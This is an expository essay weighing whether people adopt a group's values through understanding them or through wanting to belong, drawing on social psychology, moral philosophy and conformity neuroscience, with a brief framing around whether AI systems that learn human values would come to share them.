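# Do people adopt others' values because they understand them or because they want to belong?

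## Understanding, adopting and belonging: the question and its terms

Value adoption means coming to hold someone else's value as one's own, so that it guides one's choices even when nobody is watching. Some people who live among a group with different values, study it or join it come to adopt those values. Researchers disagree about why. One account holds that people change because they come to understand what the others care about and see the point of it. According to a rival account, they change because the group offers friends, an identity and approval, and they pick up its values in the process. The dispute is hard to settle by observing ordinary life, because people usually come to understand a group while also forming ties with its members.

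A student might rent a room in a house run by a small religious group. Over the winter she goes to evening classes on doctrine, and by spring she can explain why the members fast and give away part of their wages. She also eats with them every night. When she breaks her wrist, they drive her to the hospital, and by then most of her old friends have drifted away. In the summer she fasts, gives money away, prays alone in her room and calls herself a believer.

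We can't tell from the story whether the classes or the dinners led her to adopt the group's values, because both went on over the same months and each reinforced the other. She kept going to the classes partly because she liked the people, and she liked the people more once she knew why they lived as they did. To separate the two causes, we would need a student who attended only one of the two.

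Asking her would not help much either. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, the sociologists Snow and Machalek (1983) drew on the year and a half Snow spent as a participant observer among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. They found that converts reinterpret their past in the light of the new belief. One couple who had thought they were happily married said that after joining they discovered illusions had stood between them all along. So when a convert says "I saw that it was true," the conversion itself has shaped that account.

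Religious groups seldom separate understanding from belonging. The nearest thing to a comparison in Snow and Machalek's essay is between two eighteenth-century preachers. John Wesley, the principal founder of Methodism, gathered the people who responded to his preaching into small societies. His contemporary George Whitefield preached and hoped for the best, and admitted late in life that his followers were "a rope of sand". Wesley's biographer wrote that new believers needed people to befriend and instruct them, and the societies did both, so the comparison doesn't show that company mattered more than doctrine. A Nichiren Shoshu leader linked the two in the same way, saying that newcomers had to keep coming to meetings because they needed to understand a little of what chanting meant.

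### Three phenomena, and two kinds of understanding

The evidence comes mainly from three kinds of case. "Going native" is an old and rather disparaging phrase for a fieldworker who adopts the values of the people under study and stops being a detached observer. Conversion is a radical change of religious outlook, which Snow and Machalek describe as a change in the whole framework a person uses to interpret experience, rather than in a single opinion. Radicalization is the process by which someone comes to hold extreme political or religious views and, in some cases, to support or commit violence for them.

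People can join in a group's activities without fully adopting its values. Snow and Machalek point out that this often happens with religious rituals, and a study of a millenarian UFO group found only a loose link between participation and conversion. Public testimony is also a poor sign of adoption, since groups often press newcomers to give it in emotionally charged settings.

Some people conform outwardly to their group's norms without really accepting them. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied this difference early on, in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953). He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that went against their existing views, then had them write essays giving their own opinion. Some pupils were strongly instructed to back the message and promised an attractive, assured reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom.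 The pressured pupils conformed most in their essays, but the pupils with more freedom changed their attitudes most on separate before-and-after questionnaires. This held even for those whose essays had disagreed with the message.

"Understanding" can also mean two things. Predictive understanding is knowing what others value well enough to foresee what they will say and do. The student has it once she can tell that her housemates will turn down a well-paid job with shifts on the holy day. Appreciative understanding is seeing what is good about a thing as those who value it do. The student has it once she sees what a day free of work gives her housemates and why no wage would make up for its loss. A fraudster can have a great deal of predictive understanding without any appreciative understanding.

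A person can have an appreciative understanding of a value without adopting it. They may see exactly what is good about a monk's silence and still prefer a noisy house. But the two are close enough to be confused. If we say that a person has "really" understood a value only once they share it, we make the first account true by definition, and no case could count against it.

### Compliance, identification and internalization

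Kelman soon found the distinction between public conformity and private acceptance too coarse. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that he changed his mind because of religious and ideological converts of the "true believer" sort, victims of "brainwashing", and some features of child-rearing and psychotherapy. In these cases, people had clearly changed what they believed as well as what they said, but the new beliefs had not become part of their own system of values and depended heavily on outside support. He needed a separate category for sincere beliefs of this kind.

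He answered by distinguishing three processes. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward, such as approval, or to avoid a penalty, such as disapproval. In identification, the person takes on an attitude because it is part of a relationship they value and that helps define who they are. In internalization, the person takes on an attitude because its content fits values they already have. The student might keep the fast because her housemates would notice if she cooked. She might keep it because she is one of them and this is what they do. Or she might keep it because she has always admired self-control and now sees fasting as a way to achieve it.

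All three look the same from outside, since the student is not eating in each case, but they differ in when the behaviour appears. Compliance depends on surveillance, so it appears only where the other party can observe it, directly or indirectly. Identification doesn't need an observer, but it does need the relationship to be salient, meaning the person has it in mind. Internalized behaviour tends to appear whenever the underlying value is relevant, though other values and situational pressures can still override it.

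Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested this on Black first-year college students. Each heard one of four tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The interviews presented different guests, who were set apart by their introductions and by how they came across on the tape. One guest was high in "means-control", the power to supply or withhold what listeners needed to reach their own goals. Another was attractive, meaning someone with whom listeners would want a continuing relationship. A third was credible, meaning expert and trustworthy. The fourth, included for comparison, was low in all three qualities.

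The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. They filled out the first with the speaker salient and under the speaker's surveillance, the second with the speaker salient but without surveillance, and the third with neither. If the model was right, each kind of speaker should produce a different pattern of answers across the three.

Kelman found this pattern. When students had heard the powerful speaker, their change of opinion depended on surveillance. When they had heard the attractive speaker, it depended on the speaker's being salient but not on surveillance. When they had heard the credible speaker, it depended on neither.

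The middle result matters most here because it shows that a tie can change what people say even when nobody is checking, and that the change can still lapse once they stop thinking about the tie. The student's solitary prayers therefore rule out simple compliance, but they don't distinguish identification from internalization. To do that, one would have to find her a year after she had left the house and stopped thinking about it. It is unclear how far the experiment applies to such a household, since a taped speaker is a much weaker tie than people one eats with every night, and an opinion about one court decision is much narrower than a way of life. Kelman built the model for one-off, one-way persuasion and only later extended it to long relationships.

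A second experiment, from 1960, came closer to comparing the influence of groups with the influence of reasons. Listeners heard a message in favour of a new programme of science education. One version added that groups the listeners looked up to supported the programme and groups they disliked opposed it. Another version explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Kelman reports that the attitudes of listeners who heard this version depended less on having the speaker in mind. Their attitudes were also more flexible and more complex, and carried over more readily to other issues.

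Internalization in Kelman's sense starts from values the person already has. New information shows the person another way to serve those values, as when someone who cares about personal responsibility learns that a science course promotes it. Neither experiment tested the harder question of whether understanding can give people values they did not have before, so both offer only limited support for understanding as the reason people adopt values. In the 1958 experiment, the change lasted because of the speaker's credibility, which may have little to do with how deeply the students understood the argument.

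### Wanting acceptance and wanting to be right

Deutsch and Gerard drew a second distinction in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations, meaning those whose fulfilment brings good feeling and solidarity. Informational influence is influence to accept what one gets from another as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, they noted, but either can occur alone. People can say things they don't believe in order to fit in. They can also learn from an opponent they don't want to please, or accept correction from a measuring or computing machine without seeking its approval.

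Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, with 101 students at New York University, adapted a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In that task, participants match a line against three others, an easy judgment, after hearing other people answer. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others unanimously give a wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard put students behind partitions and had them answer by pressing buttons, while an accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. They told some of the students that they belonged to a group, and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. Over two series of trials, these group members made an average of 12.47 errors in the direction of the false majority, compared with 5.92 for students in the same booths who had no group. Seven of the 15 group members, but none of the 13 non-members, spontaneously mentioned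 a feeling of obligation to the others.

A group of strangers formed only minutes earlier more than doubled the errors. However, the prize for accuracy might also have given members a reason to trust the others, by making them think the others were looking harder at the lines. Deutsch and Gerard had argued beforehand that trust should not differ, since nobody in either condition had any history with the others and everyone had reason to answer correctly. The remarks about obligation support their reading. The people in the booths who had no group still averaged 5.92 errors, whereas Asch's participants averaged fewer than one when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this difference mainly to informational influence, but many of those students had not realized that their answers were anonymous.

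BCcampus' *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* gives the common account that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, while normative influence serves the goal of belonging. Kelman's attractive speaker is a reason to doubt that wanting to belong changes only what people say.

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers 41 experiments published since 2004, a few of which deal with moral questions rather than simpler judgments such as comparing lines on a card. In one, 170 students discussed torture in an online chat. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority's influence persisted in their opinions afterwards, and students with stronger moral convictions resisted it better. Another found that people conformed more on social norms and decency than on moral norms. However, a small study of 33 students reported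 strong conformity on moral dilemmas. Other people can evidently influence moral judgments, though perhaps less easily than they influence judgments of taste or manners.

### What each view predicts

The answer matters for artificial intelligence because of an argument by analogy. The argument is that people who come to understand a group's values often end up sharing them, so a neural network that learns human values in detail might come to share them too. But if people adopt a group's values because of a need to belong, meaning a lasting drive to form and keep close, caring ties, the analogy may be weak, because a network may have no such need.

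One view is that understanding changes people's values. A second is that belonging and social reward change them, social reward meaning any approval, liking or status that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. A third is that social ties matter as a source of information, since people believe those they know and trust, and friends supply evidence about which ways of living are good. On this view, the student's dinners worked in much the same way as hearing a credible speaker.

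| View | Understanding without belonging | Belonging without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding changes values | Value adoption, at least where the understanding is appreciative | Compliance, or a borrowed attitude that fades when the tie does |
| Belonging and social reward change values | Accurate knowledge of the values, and little or no adoption | Value adoption, with the reasons learned afterwards |
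| Ties supply evidence and trust | Adoption if the person has other grounds to trust the source, such as books or long observation | Adoption on trust, as far as the friends seem honest and competent |

The left-hand column describes a scholar who spends years studying a sect's writings and never meets a member. The right-hand column describes a newcomer who moves in with a group for companionship and cannot yet say what it believes. The belonging view and the trust view both predict that the newcomer will change. Their predictions differ only if the friends are warm but visibly foolish or dishonest about what they preach. On the belonging view, their warmth should still be enough to change the newcomer's values. On the trust view, friends matter as a source of evidence, so the newcomer should keep enjoying their company without adopting their values.

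## The view that understanding changes values

If fasting and solitary prayer served nothing the student in the religious house cared about in the autumn, she had acquired new values by the end of the year. That is a bigger change than Kelman's experiments tested. Understanding can explain it only if understanding can give people new values. Philosophers have made the fullest arguments that it can, starting from quite different ideas of what it means to understand a value.

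### Following an argument

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. A person chooses whether to step on, but how far they then travel does not depend on what they want. His example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who reportedly found a copy of Euclid's geometry open at the 47th theorem and swore that its conclusion was impossible. The proof relied on an earlier theorem, so Hobbes worked back from proof to proof until he reached axioms he could not reject. The proofs convinced him of something he had been sure was false, regardless of whether he liked Euclid.

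Singer thinks moral reasoning works in the same way. He imagines a member of an early human group who takes nuts that others have gathered but won't let them take hers. The others ask why the two cases differ. She can't just answer that she gains in one case and loses in the other, because the others have no reason to accept that. She might say instead that good warriors deserve a bigger share. Even if she says this only because she is a good warrior, her reason also applies to anyone who fights as well as she does, and it will stop applying to her when she is too old to fight.

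1. When I justify what I do to my own group, I need a reason that the others could accept too. "It benefits me" is not such a reason.
2. So, from an ethical point of view, my interests count for no more within the group than anyone else's.
3. My society is one among many societies, just as I am one among many people in it.
4. It is therefore inconsistent to reject "it benefits me" as a justification and accept "it benefits my society".
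5. People who reason do not, in so far as they reason, put up with an inconsistency like this. They come to give outsiders' interests the same weight as insiders'.

Singer extends the argument to all human beings and then to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain. The fifth step, a claim about psychology, is the one that matters for value adoption. The first four steps could be sound even if the fifth were false.

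Singer's evidence for this view is mostly historical. Many parts of Europe once barred foreigners from inheriting property. The French revolutionary assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, and in 1819 France dropped that limit too. He also points out that versions of the golden rule appear independently in Jewish, Confucian and Indian thought, which would be odd if ethics came only from loyalty to kin and neighbours.

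The anthropologist Edward Westermarck had noticed the same widening of concern but attributed it instead to communities growing from villages to nations, with people's sympathies growing alongside them. Singer replies that both explanations can be true. That is fair, but it means we can't tell from the history how much reasoning contributed. The revolutionaries of 1790, for example, had absorbed Enlightenment arguments and also belonged to a movement that prized brotherhood.

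Singer acknowledges that many people can follow a moral argument perfectly well and carry on as before. In Britain 94 per cent of people did not give blood, though many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors did, and swindlers can reason brilliantly. He accepts David Hume's claim that reason cannot produce action unless it combines with some desire, and he proposes the desire to avoid inconsistency. The psychologist Leon Festinger had argued that people who notice a clash among their beliefs, or between their beliefs and their conduct, feel driven to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. But they can do so without becoming more ethical, by adopting a convenient belief that removes the clash or by no longer thinking about the subject. The desires to look after oneself and one's family also evolved much earlier than the desire for consistency, and are often stronger.

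A thorough hypocrite, whose real principle is self-interest and who uses impartial talk to impress others, has no inconsistency to remove. Singer answers that a life spent on one's own pleasure tends to become dull, and that few of us could stand to deceive our friends about our principles, because deep emotional ties bind us to our community. He therefore relies partly on belonging to supply a motive where his argument most needs one.

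In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew part of his original case. The claim that my interests are one set among many describes the world, but the claim that they are no more important than other people's is a value judgement. In 1981 he had tried to reach that judgement without assuming that value judgements can be objectively true. He had since moved towards the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that some reasons for action are objective whether or not they move anybody. For example, someone who feels a toothache coming on just before a month on an island without dentists has a good reason to see a dentist today, even if all they want at that moment is to avoid an unpleasant half-hour. Singer wonders whether this is a "Pyrrhic victory", since an objective reason to give to Oxfam does nothing for the poor if it doesn't motivate people to give.

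The problem is more serious for the psychology of value adoption. If people can fully acknowledge a reason and feel no pull from it, the fifth step describes at best a tendency. Researchers have run classroom experiments with arguments about eating meat to test how strong that tendency is.

The escalator also only takes people away from the special claims of any group. It might explain how somebody came to care about foreigners or animals, but it can't explain why the student took up her housemates' fast rather than some other sect's.

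### Seeing what a situation calls for

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, treats moral understanding as something closer to perception. His example is kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly because the situation calls for it, whereas a lioness defends her cubs by instinct. To act for that reason, the person must notice what the situation calls for. If they also needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, we wouldn't count the act as kindness. What the kind person notices must therefore fully explain the act, and McDowell concludes that the virtue is this ability to notice.

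If he is right, anyone who came to see situations exactly as a kind person sees them would already have the kind person's reasons and would act on them. They would not also need a desire to belong or to win approval.

According to McDowell, no set of rules captures what kindness requires, so an outsider who doesn't care about kindness couldn't learn all of it that way. However carefully we wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, gets everything right up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, which illustrates that no finite run of examples forces a learner to go on as we would.

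Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, applies a similar thought to "thick" ethical concepts, such as coward, brutality and gratitude. The facts decide whether these concepts apply, so people can use them wrongly, and they also give people reasons to act. Some philosophers have tried to split each concept into a neutral description and an attitude of approval or disapproval. If that worked, an outsider could master the description and ignore the attitude. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains how McDowell used the point about rules to argue that this split fails. Somebody who had learned only that cowards run from danger would call a sensible retreat cowardly. To tell the two apart, they would have to ask what people find shameful in cowardice, which is a question about value.

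Williams accepts nearly all of this but rejects the conclusion that outsiders must share a value to understand it. An observer living in another society has to grasp the point of a concept imaginatively to foresee how people will use it. The observer can then report how they use it, predict what they will say about new cases and even join in their discussions, but the concept "may not really be his."

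Williams explains the difference with an example from school slang. Pupils call one of their school's buildings "Weeds", and everyone accepts that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but can say that a pupil who said so spoke truly. The outsider knows as much about Robertson's whereabouts as the pupil does and lacks only membership. With a thick concept, the observer also lacks a separate word for exactly the same things. Even so, Williams thinks the obstacle to speaking as the locals do is again "a matter of belonging to a certain culture," by which he means that the observer, unlike the locals, does not live by the concept.

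This observer is the best counterexample to the idea that understanding is enough to make someone adopt others' values. The observer has full predictive understanding and a good deal of appreciative understanding, since making the predictions requires some feeling for why the locals care. Yet the observer doesn't adopt their values. This position is at least coherent, and anthropologists' own reports are the natural evidence on whether many real observers stay in it.

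### Learning to love music

Singer and McDowell say little about how a person comes to have a value they didn't have before. Agnes Callard (2018) focuses on this change in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*. She uses "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a value one does not yet have. A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *Aspiration*, describes one of her more familiar examples, a person who takes music appreciation classes and has to work to stay awake.

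This student's reason is hard to identify. If she wanted only the course credit, she would have no reason to mind being bored, as long as she passed. If her reason is the beauty of the music, she can't properly hear it yet, and if she could, she would hardly need the class. Callard answers in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that the student knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. A proleptic reason looks ahead in this way. One side of it appeals to the person she is now, and only the person she is becoming will be able to see the other side fully.

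The example draws on a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. A new value either follows from values the person already has or it doesn't. If it does, it isn't very new. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and joins a gym to grow fond of exercise is acting on a commitment they already had. If it doesn't, the person didn't bring the value about, and it just happened to them, as an illness might.

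Callard's answer is that in aspiration the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, although we usually judge the later self by the earlier one's standards. A music student who was bored by a passage, for example, listens again, suspecting she is missing something, and counts the attempt a success only if she gets nearer to hearing it as a music lover would. Her grasp of what is good in the music gradually improves, and her love of it grows as part of the same process. Callard calls this value-learning. It gives the understanding view an account of how someone can learn to hold a value that their old values did not already support, which Kelman's experiments could not provide.

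It also helps explain Singer's unmoved reasoners. Callard imagines a feminist who realizes that, given everything else she cares about, she ought to value a kind of activism that leaves her indifferent. Realizing this doesn't make her value the activism. It may give her a motive to start changing, but she still has to learn to value it.

Callard grants that parents, teachers and lovers transform people, but says they "assist, rather than substitute for" what the learner does, because they can't usually have this effect on someone who takes no part. This bears on the obvious objection that the teacher and the other students, rather than the learner, cause the change. She is frank about how much help learners need. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes the book's description of aspirants as "characteristically needy people".

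The student surely has to take part, but that leaves open why she does. The side of her reason that appeals to her now might be admiration for the teacher, or a wish to fit in with friends who go to concerts. Callard's definition allows either. If she wants to fit in, the need to belong would keep her listening through the dull months and the understanding would come later, which is roughly what the belonging view predicts. Callard discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jean Hampton that would exclude some of these cases by separating traits people want for themselves from traits that others would like them to want. But a student who has spent a year trying to hear what her friends hear may not be able to tell whether she wants to appreciate music for herself or because her friends would like her to want it.

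If she keeps playing the records alone for years after the class ends, she has probably made the value her own, but company may still have led her to adopt it.

The account also covers only people who set out to change. In *Aspiration*, another review of the book, Thomason describes how gradual Callard thinks the process is. People thinking of becoming parents imagine the life, read about it and spend time with children, and they decide somewhere in the middle of a longer change. These people are looking for something. But a fieldworker who arrives intending only to observe, and finds two years later that she shares her hosts' values, did not aspire to them, so Callard's argument gives no particular reason to think that understanding changed her.

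### Whether the view is true by definition

None of this supports the idea that predictive understanding changes values, and Singer gives a good reason why it shouldn't. He imagines having a theory that accurately predicts whether people will give money to overseas aid or spend it on their families. When somebody asks him for a donation, he still has to decide whether to give. What people in his position do is one more fact to consider, but it doesn't determine what is worth doing. Similarly, the music student could learn to predict which recordings the critics will praise without enjoying any of them.

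The two kinds of understanding overlap. Williams's observer has to grasp the point of a concept to predict its use in unfamiliar cases, so good enough prediction may bring some appreciation. Even then, it is the appreciation that might change a person. The promising arguments all concern people who see, or begin to see, what is good about a thing.

The view also risks becoming empty, because any failure to act could be explained as a failure to understand. McDowell considers someone who seems to see a situation just as a virtuous person would but does not act. If that could really happen, virtue would require something more than perception, perhaps a desire, and would not be knowledge alone. McDowell denies that the two people ever see the situation in exactly the same way. Following Aristotle, he says the person who fails to act sees what matters only dimly, because a contrary desire clouds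 their view. On his account, when a brave person faces danger for a good cause, the risk does not count as a reason to leave, so they do not need to weigh it against the cause. Someone who still feels tempted to leave because of the risk does not see what the brave person sees. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends this idea of "silencing", along with McDowell's claim that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to want.

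This may be correct as an account of virtue, but it can't explain why people change their values, because it rules out in advance anyone who fully understands a value and doesn't share it. McDowell himself considers a closely related objection, that perception tells us how the world is and only the will can move us, so calling virtue a perception covertly includes the will in perception. He replies that much of the objection's appeal comes from picturing moral knowledge as a general principle added to neutral facts, and he has argued that no such principle exists. This reply may defend his theory of virtue against the objection, but the theory still makes no prediction about people who change their values.

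His argument also covers fewer cases than the understanding view needs to explain. He writes about knowledge, which implies getting things right, and he picks kindness because hardly anyone will deny that it is a virtue. Williams complains that he ignores conflict between cultures altogether. People also adopt the values of violent sects and criminal gangs. If those values are mistaken, the recruits have not learned to see what their situation requires, and something else must explain why their values changed.

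The understanding view can avoid circularity if its supporters define appreciative understanding without mentioning adoption. They might require that a person can apply the value to new cases in ways insiders accept, tell a fine example from a poor one, and explain what would be lost if the practice died out. A person could pass all these tests and still not live by the value. The view would then be that people who pass are more likely to adopt the value than people who can only predict, even when neither group has friends who hold it. This claim is much weaker than McDowell's thesis, and it could turn out to be false.

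Clouded sight could still explain some exceptions, but only if there were signs of it besides the failure to act. McDowell's description fits well with a housemate who believes in the fast but eats at midnight and is ashamed in the morning. It does not fit a scholar who has studied the sect's writings for twenty years, can explain the beauty of the fast better than its members can, and eats lunch untroubled.

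## The view that belonging and social reward change values

A scholar who has studied a sect's writings for twenty years without meeting a member has had nobody in the sect to please or to miss. On the belonging view, this is why the scholar can appreciate the fast without keeping it, while the student, who lived with people who kept it, took it up. This explanation is right only if people want company badly enough to change for it, and if that wish can leave them with a value they act on when they are alone.

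### A need for company

*The Need to Belong* (1995), by the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary, makes the best-known case that people need company. They argue that people want frequent, mostly pleasant contact with the same few others, and want those others to care about them in a stable way. Neither a colleague who chats every morning but wouldn't notice an illness nor a devoted sister on another continent fully meets this need.

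People want many things they don't need, so Baumeister and Leary set out nine tests for a basic motive. It should operate in all but the worst conditions, affect people's emotions, direct their thinking, harm them when they can't satisfy it, and lead them to try to satisfy it. It should also apply to everyone, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and affect more than a person's immediate state of mind. They argued that the need to belong meets these tests. For example, boys who had never met formed loyal groups within days at a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1950s, and members of temporary encounter groups resist the idea of the group dissolving.

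Baumeister and Leary also expected the need to belong to ease once a person has enough relationships, and they expected new relationships to be able to replace old ones. If so, people who have just lost their friends should be especially open to a new group and not very particular about what it believes. The student's old friends drifted away the same winter she grew close to her housemates.

But none of the nine tests requires people to share their friends' values. Families often stay close while disagreeing about religion. The theory offers a motive for changing one's values, but the belonging view still needs an explanation of how being around others affects what a person thinks is right.

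In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a social intuitionist model, in which people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and then reason to defend them. He describes interviews about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story had ruled out, and many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

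If private reasoning mostly defends what a person already feels, it will seldom change their mind. Haidt allows that it sometimes does, but he thinks other people change a person's mind far more often. A friend's argument can set off a new intuition in the listener, and a friend's judgment can influence them even without an argument, because people quickly pick up the norms of those around them.

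Only the second of these clearly favours the belonging view. Suppose a friend describes how frightened a calf is on its way to slaughter, and the listener sees something cruel in it for the first time. The friend has helped her appreciate something, as the understanding view would predict. Haidt's model is a better argument against solitary reasoning than for a need to belong.

### Disagreement as an error signal

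Neuroscientists have looked for a learning mechanism behind conformity. They start from reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward and punishment. In its simplest mathematical form, a learner keeps an estimate V of how good something is and corrects it after each outcome:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the learner gets, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the learner reacts. The part in brackets is the prediction error. If α is 0.5, a learner who expected a reward of 5 and got 3 will expect 4 next time. The proposal is that discovering that one disagrees with a group acts like a disappointing reward.

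Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, tested this by asking participants in a brain scanner to rate the attractiveness of women's faces, then showing them what they took to be the group's rating. A review, *The neuroscience of social conformity*, reports that when the two ratings differed, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, a frontal region that helps process conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to expected reward. The size of these signals predicted whether participants would later move their own rating towards the group's. Klucharev and Shestakova (2012), in *Neurological signatures of social influence*, report that people conformed less after magnetic stimulation had reduced activity in the medial frontal region, so the signal probably helps to cause the change.

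People could still be changing their ratings only out of politeness. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, tried to rule this out by measuring how participants' brains responded to the faces later. Fourteen young men rated 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings they saw a computer-generated number presented as the average rating from several hundred other young men. This number was two or three points above the participant's own rating for about 30 faces, and two or three points below it for another 30. About half an hour later the men rated all the faces again in a scanner, without seeing any group ratings.

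Zaki and colleagues compared faces that the men had at first found equally attractive. The men's ratings rose by 0.10 of a point for faces that their peers had supposedly liked more, and fell by 0.33 for faces that their peers had supposedly liked less. The nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that track how much a person values something, also responded more strongly to the faces that peers had supposedly preferred. The same regions responded when the men won two dollars in a separate game. The researchers concluded that the men had privately accepted the group's view, since people have no clear way to fake activity in these regions to be polite.

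That is a reasonable inference from a very small experiment. The shift amounts to less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and half an hour is a short time to hold a value. By contrast, in an earlier study that Zaki and colleagues discuss, teenagers moved their ratings of songs towards the songs' popularity without a matching change in activity in the value regions. Activity rose instead in regions that the researchers linked to anxiety about rejection. The teenagers gave their second rating within seconds of seeing the popularity score, which may have put more pressure on them to conform.

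The original error signal has also been hard to confirm. Overgaauw and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits*, scanned 42 women and found no extra activity in the rostral cingulate zone when they disagreed with a group. The nucleus accumbens became more active when they agreed, whereas Klucharev's team had found less activity there when people disagreed. Both results fit the idea that agreement is rewarding, but they are different signals.

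### Whether agreeing is rewarding

These experiments show that a group's opinion can alter how much people value something, but they provide much less evidence about why. Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, found that agreeing with two reviewers about a piece of music activated a reward region in 28 adults. The researchers had presented the reviewers as experts, so the adults may have just been glad to learn that they had good taste. *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, a study that measured the brain's magnetic fields, acknowledges that the error signal seems to appear whether people want approval or guidance. Detecting the signal therefore doesn't show which they wanted.

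Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) did separate them, using a different design, in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*. They brought 60 people to the laboratory in groups of three and let them meet. Each person then watched dots appear on a screen, marked where the first one had been and said how confident they were. Next, they saw a partner's answer. On half the trials they could revise their own answer, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Some partners moved their answers a long way towards the participant's, and others barely changed theirs. Participants believed that two of their four partners were people and two were computers, but the researchers had simulated all four.

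People who felt unsure moved further towards their partner's answer, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. They also moved further towards partners who had just moved towards them, but only when they thought the partner was human. So part of the change came from wanting to be right, and part from something like politeness. The second part supports the belonging view, though people can reciprocate when judging the position of a dot without caring much about the answer.

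If agreement is itself a reward, people should be willing to give up other rewards for it. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, taught 30 students how likely each of several slots was to pay out a fictitious dollar. The students then chose between pairs of slots after seeing which one most "previous gamblers" had picked. They chose the worse slot more often when the majority had picked it, even though they still knew the odds almost perfectly at the end. When the two slots were equally good, they chose the majority's pick 66 per cent of the time.

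Mistry and Liljeholm modelled this by adding a term for company to the reward from each choice:

R = m + w·c

In this equation, m is the money, c is the share of earlier players who picked the same slot, and w is how much the person values agreement. The average w was 0.39, so joining a unanimous group was worth about 39 imaginary cents, though this varied widely between students. They might have gone along with the group less if the money had been real.

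Liljeholm later found evidence against this interpretation. In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) had 359 people gamble online in groups of three for real bonuses. Everyone saw what the other two had chosen and what each option had paid. People were more likely to stick with an option that had just lost if the other two had also chosen it. The screen also changed colour depending on whether the person had won and whether the group had agreed. Pleasant events usually make whatever accompanies them more pleasant. Colours that accompanied winning did become more pleasant, at least for people who kept their winnings, but colours that accompanied agreement did not.

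Mauter and Liljeholm found that a model in which people copy others, while separately pursuing money, fitted gamblers' choices better than a model in which agreement feels good. They also cite a 2021 brain study that looked for a signal common to social and ordinary rewards and did not find one. Copying without pleasure would be a problem for the belonging view, because people would be adopting one another's choices without any social reward. However, these gamblers were strangers on a screen who could not befriend or shun each other. The researchers accept that reward may matter more where people risk ostracism, as they would in a shared house.

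### From approval to pride

People keep promises to the dead and tidy houses that nobody visits. Even if approval is rewarding, the simple learning rule doesn't easily explain how a value could outlast it. Once the approval stops, r drops to zero and V sinks towards zero, so the student should stop fasting once nobody is there to admire it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motives as a possible model for machine ones, has proposed a way around this problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes an innate brain signal that he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone else thinks about them with good feelings, and bad when those feelings are bad. The effect is strongest with "friends and idols", people they like and see as important. Therefore, 13-year-olds will copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately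 defy, 40-year-olds.

The process begins face to face. When the student turns down lunch and a housemate smiles, the student feels a little pleasure. Byrnes thinks the signal also responds to thoughts, so the student can get a fainter version of that pleasure by imagining the housemate's smile, which is much easier than getting a real one. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, by briefly turning their attention to how they would look to others.

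The habit then shapes what people regard as their real selves. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and look down on readers, they will come to see walking as what they truly want and reading as a weakness. They might say they missed their walk because they are addicted to a silly book. Among bookish friends, they would blame restlessness for keeping them from reading. They have the same two urges in both cases, but they are proud of a different one, and so they use willpower to support that one and would strengthen it if they could.

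By this stage the student can fast alone. Each time she skips a meal, she faintly imagines how her housemates would see her and feels proud. Knowing that no one will find out doesn't immediately remove the feeling. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and still feeling nervous, despite being certain that the spider can't get out.

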